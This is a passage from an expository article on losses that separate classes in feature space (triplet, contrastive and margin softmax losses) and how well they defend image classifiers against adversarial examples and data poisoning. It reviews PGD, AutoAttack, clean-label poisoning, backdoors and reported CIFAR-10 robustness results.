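# Losses that separate classes in feature space, and their use against adversarial examples and data poisoning

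## How classifiers separate classes, and how attackers exploit them

A neural image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, a formula that measures how wrong its answers are. Most classifiers use a loss that depends only on how much higher the right class scores than the others. A smaller family of losses also acts on the network's internal representations of the examples, pulling those of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. This family includes the triplet loss, softmax losses with a margin, and losses based on class centres.

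Researchers developed these losses largely for recognition tasks such as face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. From about 2018 they also tried them as a defence, first against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong) and then against tampered training data. Several of these defences turned out to be much weaker than they first seemed when researchers tested them with well-designed attacks.

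### From an image to a class

Many of the results use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and ship. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image enters the network as 3,072 numbers. The network transforms these layer by layer into other lists of numbers. The penultimate layer's output is the image's feature, typically a vector of a few hundred numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

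The last layer holds one weight vector $w_j$ and one constant $b_j$ for each class $j$. From the feature $f$ it computes a raw score per class, the logit $z_j = w_j \cdot f + b_j$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For an image whose true class is $y$, the softmax cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that class:

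$$L = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Big)$$

The second form shows that the loss depends only on the leads $z_y - z_j$. If the correct logit leads each of the nine others by 2, the loss is about 0.80. With a lead of 5 it is about 0.06, and with a lead of 10 about 0.0004. The loss never reaches zero, but beyond a lead of 10 training can barely reduce it further.

A network can also widen the lead by lengthening its features. In *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016) leave out the constant and write the logit as $\|w_j\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the feature and the class's weight vector. Doubling the length of every feature therefore doubles every lead without changing any directions. This is why they object that the softmax loss "does not explicitly encourage" compact or separable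 classes, although ordinary training may well produce them anyway.

### Compactness, separation and margin

A simple network might have two classes, cats and dogs, and only two features, with the first serving as the cat logit and the second as the dog logit. If the cat logit is the horizontal coordinate and the dog logit the vertical one, the boundary between the classes is the diagonal through the origin, with cats below it and dogs above. Suppose one cat is at (10, 3), another is at (30, 22), and a dog is at (22, 30). The correct logit leads by 7 or 8 in each case, so each loss is below 0.001. Yet the second cat is about 28 units from the first cat and only about 11 from the dog.

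Compactness is how tightly the features of one class cluster, and these two cats are not tightly clustered. Separation is how far apart the clusters of different classes lie. If both were high, the drawing would show the cats in a small disc near the horizontal axis, the dogs in a small disc near the vertical axis, and a wide empty strip between them. This aim is much older than deep learning. In *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning*, Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022) liken it to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936, which projects the data so that variance is small within classes and large between them.

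A margin is an extra gap that a loss requires between the right class and the others. With a margin, a cat just below the diagonal still has a sizeable loss until it lies a set amount further down. That amount can be a distance between features, which here is the width of the strip. It can also be an angle measured from the origin, which ranks the two cats differently from their logits. The first cat lies about 28 degrees below the diagonal and the second only about 9, although the second has the larger logit lead. Or the margin can be a distance between inputs, meaning how much the picture must change before the classifier's answer changes. An attacker who alters pictures has to overcome this input margin, but most of the losses in this family set a feature distance or an angle instead.

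### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly at test time so that the model misclassifies it. The size limit on the change, written ε, is set by convention. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, which means that each colour value in a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can go up or down by at most 8. The change is hard to see.

The standard way of finding such an input is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it:

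$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each colour value to increase the loss. At each iteration, the attack moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. This is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights, whereas a black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

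PGD may stop well short of the worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

Their defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. In place of the ordinary loss it minimises the loss at the worst allowed change δ:

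$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images against the current model, then updates the weights θ on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same wide architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly. This is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack of that size, because a better attack can only lower it.

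In the same experiments, networks trained against a one-step attack at this ε learned to handle that attack's rather uniform output but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every image in one class. Even when training against attacks works, it lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

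### Testing a defence

A defence can survive PGD without being robust. In gradient masking, the model gives attacks useless gradients while adversarial examples still exist close by. Cross-entropy itself offers a route to it. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

and when $p_y$ is very near 1, every term is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then stays where it started. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in this state. They divided its logits by constants of up to 1,000, which changes none of its decisions, and PGD began to work. Against the unscaled model, an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% robust accuracy; their full set of attacks left 40.22%. The point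 matters for separation losses in particular, since a loss that rewards large gaps between logits can produce just this effect.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the problem was common. Of the nine defences they examined from a single conference, seven relied on unusable gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one in part. They also listed signs that a defence has probably hidden its weak points: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or an attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails, even though it could replace the image with any other.

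Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. It has four parts:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that picks its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same procedure on a different loss, the lead of the right logit divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so large logits cannot hide the gradient. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
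- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

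A fixed set of attacks is still not tailored to the defence being tested. The designer of an adaptive attack studies a particular defence and builds the attack to defeat it. By 2020 most papers on defences included some attempt at an adaptive attack, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked how good these attempts were in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They took thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They think this work cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

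The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of 0.0% and a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The second entry on RobustBench, MeanSparse, adds an operator that damps small variations in the features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% when the attacker computes gradients through a smooth substitute for that operator, so it ranks second. The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson et al. (2024) estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90%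 on such images, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their label says.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker slips altered examples into the training data, and the network learns the fault along with everything else.

In clean-label poisoning, the added examples look correctly labelled, so a person checking the data would accept them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes a simple method. The attacker picks a target, such as one photograph of an aeroplane that the network will classify after training, and a base image from another class, such as a frog. The attacker then alters the frog image until its feature nearly matches the aeroplane's, while keeping its pixels close enough to the original that a person still sees a correctly labelled frog. When the victim trains the network on this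 image, the boundary in feature space shifts to put it on the frog side, and the nearby aeroplane ends up on that side too. The attacker does not change the aeroplane photograph or any label. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates a variant in which several altered frogs surround the target.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that makes the model output a chosen class whenever a trigger is present, such as a small yellow square in the corner of the picture. The attacker adds the square to some training images labelled as the chosen class, and the network learns to associate the square strongly with that class. The model still classifies images without the square normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns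 to the attacker's class. The planted images may have false or correct labels, so a backdoor attack can also be clean-label.

### The case for wider gaps

All these attacks exploit where features lie. The last layer receives only the feature, so an adversarial example can change the answer only by moving the feature across a boundary into another class's region. In measurements on attacked images, features do move towards the false class. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that does this directly by altering the input until its feature matches that of an ordinary image from another class. The attacker moves the poisoned frog's feature in the same way before training. If the feature had farther to move, a small change to the pixels might not be enough.

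*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) states most bluntly the hypothesis behind this whole family of defences, that adversarial perturbations exist mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space and cross-entropy sets no explicit margin to keep them apart. The paper adds a geometric argument. Under the allowed changes, an image can produce a set of features, and λ is the furthest that this set reaches from its centre. If the closest images of different classes lie more than 2λ apart in feature space, their sets cannot overlap, so no allowed change can turn one class into the other.

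The argument holds for a given λ, but λ also depends on the network. Doubling every feature doubles both the gap and λ, so the attack is no harder.

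## The triplet loss and triplet-based adversarial training

The triplet loss uses three images at a time: an anchor, a positive from the same class, and a negative from a different class. The loss is zero when the anchor's feature is closer to the positive's than to the negative's by at least a set margin. It depends only on the distances between features, not on class scores.

### Origins in face recognition

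The triplet loss comes from metric learning, the study of learning distances that are small between similar items and large between dissimilar ones. Ghojogh and colleagues trace the first such method to a 2002 paper by Xing and others. It stretched the input space to make the total squared distance between similar pairs as small as possible. Shrinking every distance to zero would meet that goal but be useless, so the method also required the distances between dissimilar pairs to add up to at least a fixed amount. In 2006 Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul applied a margin to classifiers that label an item by its nearest neighbours. Their work was the basis for the triplet loss that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used to train a deep network in *FaceNet*.

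FaceNet is a face recognition system from Google. An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a face recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training data. Researchers had previously trained a classifier on known people and used the output of an inner layer as the feature, hoping it would also work for new people. Schroff and colleagues instead trained the feature directly, using the triplet loss. Their network turns each photograph into 128 numbers, and two photographs count as the same person if the squared distance between their features is below a threshold. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face pairs, FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time and made 30% fewer errors than the best published system. Researchers have since used the triplet loss in other image classifiers and on the internal activations of language models.

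### How the loss works

Write $D(a,p)$ for the distance between the features of the anchor and the positive, and $D(a,n)$ for the distance between those of the anchor and the negative. A triplet satisfies the loss if

$$D(a,p) + \alpha \le D(a,n)$$

where α is the margin, here a distance between features. If the triplet breaks this rule, it does so by the amount $D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha$. The loss is that amount, or zero if the triplet obeys the rule:

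$$L = \big[D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha\big]_+ \qquad \text{with } [x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$$

Suppose that the positive lies 0.40 from the anchor, the negative lies 0.30 from it, and the margin is 0.05. The negative ought to be at least 0.45 away, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.15. Training lowers this by moving all three features. If D is the squared straight-line distance, following the gradient downhill gives these directions:

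$$\Delta p \propto a - p, \qquad \Delta n \propto n - a, \qquad \Delta a \propto p - n$$

The positive moves straight towards the anchor, and the negative moves straight away from it. The anchor moves in the direction from the negative to the positive. The same weights produce every feature, so a real update only approximates these moves. Once the distances from the anchor reach, say, 0.34 for the positive and 0.39 for the negative, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

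At that point the positive is still 0.34 from the anchor. The loss constrains only the relative size of the two distances, so it does not require a class to be compact. Schroff and colleagues think this suits faces. In their view, a loss on pairs of images draws all photographs of a person towards a single point, whereas the triplet loss lets them spread out as long as photographs of other people are farther away.

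A fixed margin also needs a fixed scale. Doubling every feature would quadruple the squared distances, so the network could meet the margin by enlarging the features without changing their relative positions. Schroff and colleagues prevent this by scaling every feature to length 1. Squared distances then range from 0 to 4, and they set the margin α to 0.2.

### Choosing the negative

How much a triplet teaches the network depends on the negative. With the positive at 0.40 and a margin of 0.05, there are three cases:

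| Type of negative | Distance from the anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: closer than the positive | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Semi-hard: farther than the positive, but by less than the margin | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Easy: farther than the positive by at least the margin | 0.60 | 0 |

A triplet with an easy negative gives no gradient. It neither pulls the positive toward the anchor nor pushes the negative away, so computing it does not help train the network. Easy negatives become more common as training succeeds. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each of its ten classes, which allows about 11 trillion triplets, but in a partly trained network a random negative is usually already far from the anchor.

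Taking the closest negative every time is infeasible because it requires searching the whole training set at each update. Schroff and colleagues also warn that mislabelled and poor-quality photographs would dominate the selection. They found that the closest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same feature.

This can happen because collapsing the network can lower the loss. In a collapsed network both distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly α. A hard negative gives a loss above α (0.15 in the example, where the margin α is 0.05), so collapsing lowers it. A semi-hard negative gives a loss below α, so collapsing would raise it.

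Schroff and colleagues therefore preferred semi-hard negatives and searched for them only within the current batch, which works only if the batch is large enough to contain some. They used about 1,800 faces per batch, with around 40 of each chosen person, and trained for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a CPU cluster. Softmax losses with a margin avoid the search by comparing each image with one vector per class instead of with other images.

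### An attacked image as the anchor

A triplet loss on clean images widens the gaps between classes relative to the spread within them, but it doesn't measure how far an attack can move a feature. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) first examined that movement by running PGD on CIFAR-10 test images and plotting the penultimate features with t-SNE. This technique draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and largely preserves which points are neighbours. In an ordinarily trained network, attacked truck images misclassified as birds sat in the middle of the cluster of real birds. Adversarial training moved some of them out of the cluster, but most remained inside.

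They also measured how far the attacked images had strayed from their own class. In the ordinary network, the average distance from an attacked image to the clean images of its true class was 3.60 times the average distance between those clean images. Adversarial training cut this ratio to 1.34. It had already removed most of the movement, and Mao and colleagues set out to reduce what was left by adding a triplet loss to it. Each training step runs as follows:

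1. Take a batch of clean images and, for each one, another clean image of the same class to serve as the positive.
2. Run PGD on each image in the batch to raise its cross-entropy loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. The altered image is the anchor.
3. Take a pool of further clean images, 500 for CIFAR-10. For each anchor, find the image in the pool that has a different class and the closest feature. This is the negative.
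4. Compute the full loss and update the weights.

Searching a pool of limited size is their way of getting negatives that are hard but not the hardest in the training set. The distance compares only the directions of two features:

$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance D is 0 when two features point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the worked example used this distance, the anchor might be an attacked frog whose features are about 53 degrees from those of a clean frog and about 46 degrees from those of a clean cat. Lengthening the features would not help the network, because D ignores length.

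With $x'$ for the attacked image, $x_p$ and $x_n$ for the positive and the negative, and $f$ for the feature, the full loss for one triplet is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x', y) + \lambda_1 \big[D(f(x'), f(x_p)) - D(f(x'), f(x_n)) + \alpha\big]_+ + \lambda_2 \big(\|f(x')\| + \|f(x_p)\| + \|f(x_n)\|\big)$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{CE}}$ trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly. The last term penalizes long feature vectors, which cross-entropy alone rewards. For CIFAR-10, the weights were $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, and the margin was 0.03. Mao and colleagues also added a second triplet term with a different positive example and the same negative example.

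The attacked image is the anchor because the anchor appears in both distances, so the loss pulls it towards its true class and pushes it away from the nearest image of another class. If the clean image were the anchor and the attacked image the positive, the loss would still pull the attacked image towards its true class but would not directly push it away from the other class.

Leaving the triplet loss out of the attack saves computation. PGD is needed only for the one adversarial image in each triplet, so most of the extra computation is for finding the negatives. One update took 1.80 seconds with random negatives, 2.69 seconds with a pool of 500 and 5.99 seconds with a pool of 2,000.

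### Results and retest on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues compared their method with plain adversarial training and with adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. They also trained two variants of their own method, one with random negatives and one with the clean image as anchor. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255. Both attacks use 20 steps of PGD. The attack in the last column starts from 20 random points and counts as successful if any run succeeds.

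| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 |
| Triplet loss, clean anchor | 86.19 | 49.70 | 49.15 |
| Triplet loss, full method | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 |

The full method gains 4.82 percentage points over adversarial training against the stronger attack and loses less than one point on clean images. With random negatives, the method does well against a single run of PGD, but with 20 starts its accuracy falls to the level of plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is about six points lower. Restarts alone reduce its accuracy by more than four points, which suggests that single runs had been getting stuck.

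The choice of anchor matters less. Using the clean image as the anchor lowers the score by about one point, which may be within the variation between training runs. Two models with the same pool size of 500 differed by about as much under single-start PGD. The main model scored 51.59%, and the one in a separate comparison of pool sizes scored 50.46%. For the same reason, the best result in that comparison, 51.22% with a pool of 1,000, is weak evidence that 1,000 is the ideal size.

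Gains in other tests were mixed. None of the models had been trained on PGD with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change. Against this attack, the triplet model classified 41.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 36.8% for the adversarially trained model. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the improvement under 20-step PGD was only about half a percentage point.

Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, is harder. The strongest attack Mao and colleagues tried there was the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which lowers the correct class's logit relative to the highest other logit instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. Under this attack, accuracy was 17.34% with adversarial training and 17.48% with the triplet loss. Clean accuracy fell from 44.77% with adversarial training to 40.89% with the triplet loss.

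Croce and Hein later obtained the CIFAR-10 model from its authors and ran AutoAttack on it. Robust accuracy means little across networks of different sizes, but they list the same architecture, a WideResNet-34-10, for the triplet model and for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. It is also the architecture of their model trained with TRADES, a method from 2019 that penalises any difference between the class probabilities for a clean image and those for its attacked version. Their results are again in per cent:

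| Training method | Clean images | Improved PGD on cross-entropy | Attack on the logit ratio | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| Triplet loss | 86.21 | 49.65 | 47.44 | 47.41 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.08 |

The triplet model keeps a lead of 3.37 points, about 70% of the original gain. Most of the lost gain disappeared when the attack switched from cross-entropy to the logit ratio. This change lowered the triplet model's accuracy by 2.21 points and the adversarially trained model's by only 0.47, so tests based on cross-entropy had somewhat overstated the benefit of the triplet loss. There is no sign of serious gradient masking, as the black-box Square Attack left accuracy at 56.98% and was much weaker than the gradient-based attacks.

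TRADES did considerably better than the triplet loss, although it uses no negatives and sets no margin between classes. (Croce and Hein tested TRADES at ε = 0.031, almost the same as 8/255.) The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that keeping an attacked image close to its clean version may matter more than pushing classes apart.

Measurements by Mao and colleagues also support this. Their loss cut the ratio for distance to the true class from 1.34 to 1.19, while the ratio for the false class, measured on the attacked images that fooled the network, rose only from 1.05 to 1.09. The failure of random negatives does not contradict this, because an easy negative turns off both the pull toward the positive example and the push away from the negative one.

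### A triplet loss on the logits

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) combined the two ideas differently. The anchor is also an attacked image, but the positive is the clean version of that image. The negative is a random image from the class that the network wrongly assigns to the anchor. The cross-entropy part of the loss covers both clean and attacked images.

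They apply the triplet loss to the output of the last layer, the logits, and measure distance by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest difference in any single logit. If the logits of two images differ by 1, 0.5 and 4 for three classes, the distance is 4, and at that moment the loss acts only on the third logit. Mao and colleagues chose the penultimate layer, which usually has many more numbers than the logits, because they expected it to preserve more information. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found little difference. Robust accuracy was 96.72% with the triplet loss on the penultimate layer and 96.34% with it on the logits.

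A bigger concern is that Li and colleagues' triplet term doesn't constrain the size of the logits. The network can meet the margin partly by enlarging them, which can mask its gradients.

Their experiments give some reason for caution. Networks trained on attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, in one step or several, had almost no robustness to the C&W attack, whereas networks trained on C&W resisted both kinds fairly well. Training on a mixture gave more even protection, though not the best result against either kind.

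Li and colleagues also added their triplet loss to existing defences, including thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a string of bits. In the stronger of two versions, the error rate fell from 20.9% to 13.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images and from 10.1% to 7.2% on clean ones. But thermometer encoding relies on gradients being unusable, as Li and colleagues note, so a low error rate under a gradient attack is poor evidence of robustness. The paper appeared before AutoAttack, and its results rest on older attacks.

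### Attacks on metric-learning models

The networks of Mao and of Li still classify through class scores. A metric-learning model such as FaceNet instead stores the features of some reference images and gives a new image the class of the reference with the nearest features. An attacker therefore has to alter the image until its features are closer to those of a reference from another class than to those of any reference from its own.

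*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested how easy this is on three standard datasets of birds, cars and products sold online. Models with ordinary training gave the right class for at least 59.1% of clean images, but for at most 4.0% under PGD. These models are trained to place the features of different classes far apart, but this gave almost no protection.

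Adversarial training is more complicated with the triplet loss than with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss for an image depends only on that image, so PGD can attack each image separately. The triplet loss also depends on two other images, so the worst perturbation of one image depends on which others are in the batch. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only the cross-entropy loss, but this isn't possible for a pure metric-learning model, which has no cross-entropy loss.

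Panum and colleagues considered three ways of setting up the problem. The most direct one alters every image in the dataset at once to make the total loss as high as possible, which is far too expensive. A cheaper version alters only one member of each triplet. Their remaining option leaves the images in the metric loss clean and adds a penalty on how far an attack can move each feature:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big[ \hat{L}(x_i) + \lambda \max_{\|z - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} d(f(z), f(x_i)) \Big]$$

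Here $\hat{L}(x_i)$ is the average metric loss of image $x_i$ over its possible partners in the dataset, and $d$ is the distance between features. The maximum is the furthest an allowed change can move the image's feature. This version limits that distance directly, while the metric loss keeps the classes apart.

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by a factor of 5 to 76. On the product images, the adversarially trained model scored 53.6% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 1% of its range. An ordinary model scored 71.8% on clean product images. The 1% limit is about a third of the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the figures are not comparable with those for classifiers.

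Panum and colleagues also attacked models that earlier work had tried to make robust through training that didn't account for the dependence on other images, and found them less robust than reported. Researchers are still working on the problem, for instance in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025).

### Newer contrastive variants

More recent work on classifiers often replaces the triplet loss with a contrastive loss, which compares each image with many others at once. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) names the two aims that the triplet loss combines. Alignment means keeping the feature of an attacked image close to that of its clean version, and exclusion means keeping an image's feature away from those of other classes.

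They checked both in networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point the same way and 0 for features at right angles. The similarity was mostly 0.85 to 0.99 between clean images and their attacked versions, and mostly 0.1 to 0.5 between images of different classes, though some of the latter pairs reached 0.6 or more.

Zhou and colleagues argue that pushing two images of different classes apart can do harm, because the push may drive a correctly classified image out of its own region and into that of a third class. Their exclusion loss therefore acts only when the network assigns both images to the same class $h$. It then lowers the probability of that class:

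$$L = \beta \sqrt{\hat{p}_h \, p^{o}_h} + (1 - \beta)\sqrt{p_h \, \hat{p}^{o}_h}$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability of class $h$ for the original image, and $p^o_h$ is the same probability for the negative. A hat marks a value that training treats as a constant. When the weight β is close to 1, training almost entirely changes the negative's probabilities rather than the original image's.

This loss needs negatives that the network confuses with the original image. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, searching the batch for one failed at least 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues instead make one by running ten steps of PGD on an image from another class to make the network give it the original image's label. This always supplies a candidate but requires a second attack for each image. For alignment, they multiply each feature vector, element by element, by the last layer's weights for the relevant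 class, which gives the same emphasis to the clean and attacked versions. They report that adding both parts to existing forms of adversarial training greatly improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

MOREL, which Hotegni and Peitz (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, propose, also has a separate term for each aim. During training, extra layers turn each penultimate feature into a shorter vector, and the new losses act on these vectors. The extra layers are not part of the final model, so it costs no more to run. The alignment term is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of a clean image and its attacked version. A contrastive term handles separation. For image $j$ it is

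$$L_j = -\frac{1}{|P(j)|} \sum_{p \in P(j)} \log \frac{e^{t_j \cdot t_p / \tau}}{\sum_{q \neq j} e^{t_j \cdot t_q / \tau}}$$

where $t$ is an image's vector scaled to length 1, $P(j)$ is the set of other images in the batch with the same class, and τ sets how sharply the loss concentrates on the closest images. The loss is low when images of the same class are much more similar to image $j$ than the rest of the batch is. The most similar negatives contribute most to the gradient, so there is no separate search for hard ones.

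Hotegni and Peitz add these terms to established methods, including TRADES and MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images. The gains on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18, are modest. The best MART model's accuracy rose from 51.63% to 52.08% under 20-step PGD, and from 41.40% to 41.75% under a version of the C&W attack, the strongest attack in their tests.

They also report AutoAttack results, but these cannot be right as printed. The main results list the final version of the MART-based model at 69.91% under AutoAttack and 45.27% under Square Attack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so a standard run could not give a score above 45.27%. A later comparison in the same paper lists the model's AutoAttack score as exactly 45.27%, which suggests a labelling error.

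In that comparison, removing the separation term lowered robust accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.16 points. One likely reason is that its weight was 100,000 times smaller than the alignment term's. After training, the average distance between images of the same class was still about 90% of the average distance between images of different classes, while the similarity between clean and attacked versions of an image was above 0.99. MOREL is therefore mostly a test of alignment, and provides little evidence on whether wider gaps between classes help.

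In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) use a contrastive loss without class labels. They first train the network to give a clean image and its attacked copies similar features, and to give different images dissimilar features, even when the images belong to the same class. They then freeze the network and train only a final classification layer. At ε = 0.03, their largest network, ResNet-50, had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 68.67% under PGD and 59.85% under C&W.

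Ghosh and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". In their results, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 55.28%, while PGD, a multi-step attack, reduced it only to 68.67%. The one-step attack was also stronger than PGD on both of their smaller networks. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of gradient masking, although poor attack settings could also produce it. In either case, the PGD figure probably overstates the network's robustness.

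## Softmax losses with a margin

Softmax losses with a margin compare each image's feature vector with the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, instead of with other images. During training they lower the true class's logit by a set rule, so the feature vector has to lie closer to that class's weight vector than correct classification requires. Researchers developed the main versions between 2016 and 2018, mostly for face recognition, and later tried them in adversarial training.

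### From logits to angles

A logit can be written as $\|w_j\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_j$, so it depends on the lengths of the weight vector $w_j$ and the feature $f$ as well as the angle $\theta_j$ between them. Margin losses are designed to remove the dependence on the lengths.

Unequal weight lengths shift the boundary between classes. Suppose $w_1$ is twice as long as $w_2$, and a feature points along $w_2$, 60° away from $w_1$. The two logits are equal, because 2 cos 60° = cos 0°, so the feature lies on the boundary. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) found that classes with more training images tended to have longer weight vectors. The network had in effect learned which people were common in the training data, which does not help it recognise people it has never seen. Normalising the weights, by scaling each $w_j$ to length 1, removes this bias.

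Longer features also lower the loss without improving any angle, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, point out that networks lengthen the features of easy images most. A face recognition system usually compares two photographs by the cosine between their features, so the extra length is useless to it. Normalising the features gives them all the same length $s$, and the logit becomes

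$$z_j = s\cos\theta_j$$

With two classes, the boundary is now $\cos\theta_1 = \cos\theta_2$, the line halfway between the two weight vectors.

Feature normalisation also changes how much each image affects training. Dividing a feature by its length divides its gradient by the same number, so short features get larger gradients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, note that blurred or otherwise poor photographs tend to have short features, and they liken the effect to hard-example mining. In their tests, normalisation improved performance on MegaFace, a benchmark with many low-quality images, but slightly reduced it on the cleaner photographs of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

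Normalisation without a margin can lower accuracy. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) found in *ArcFace* that it reduced accuracy from 99.08% to 98.56% on LFW, and from 92.33% to 88.72% on AgeDB-30, which pairs photographs of people at different ages.

### Three kinds of margin

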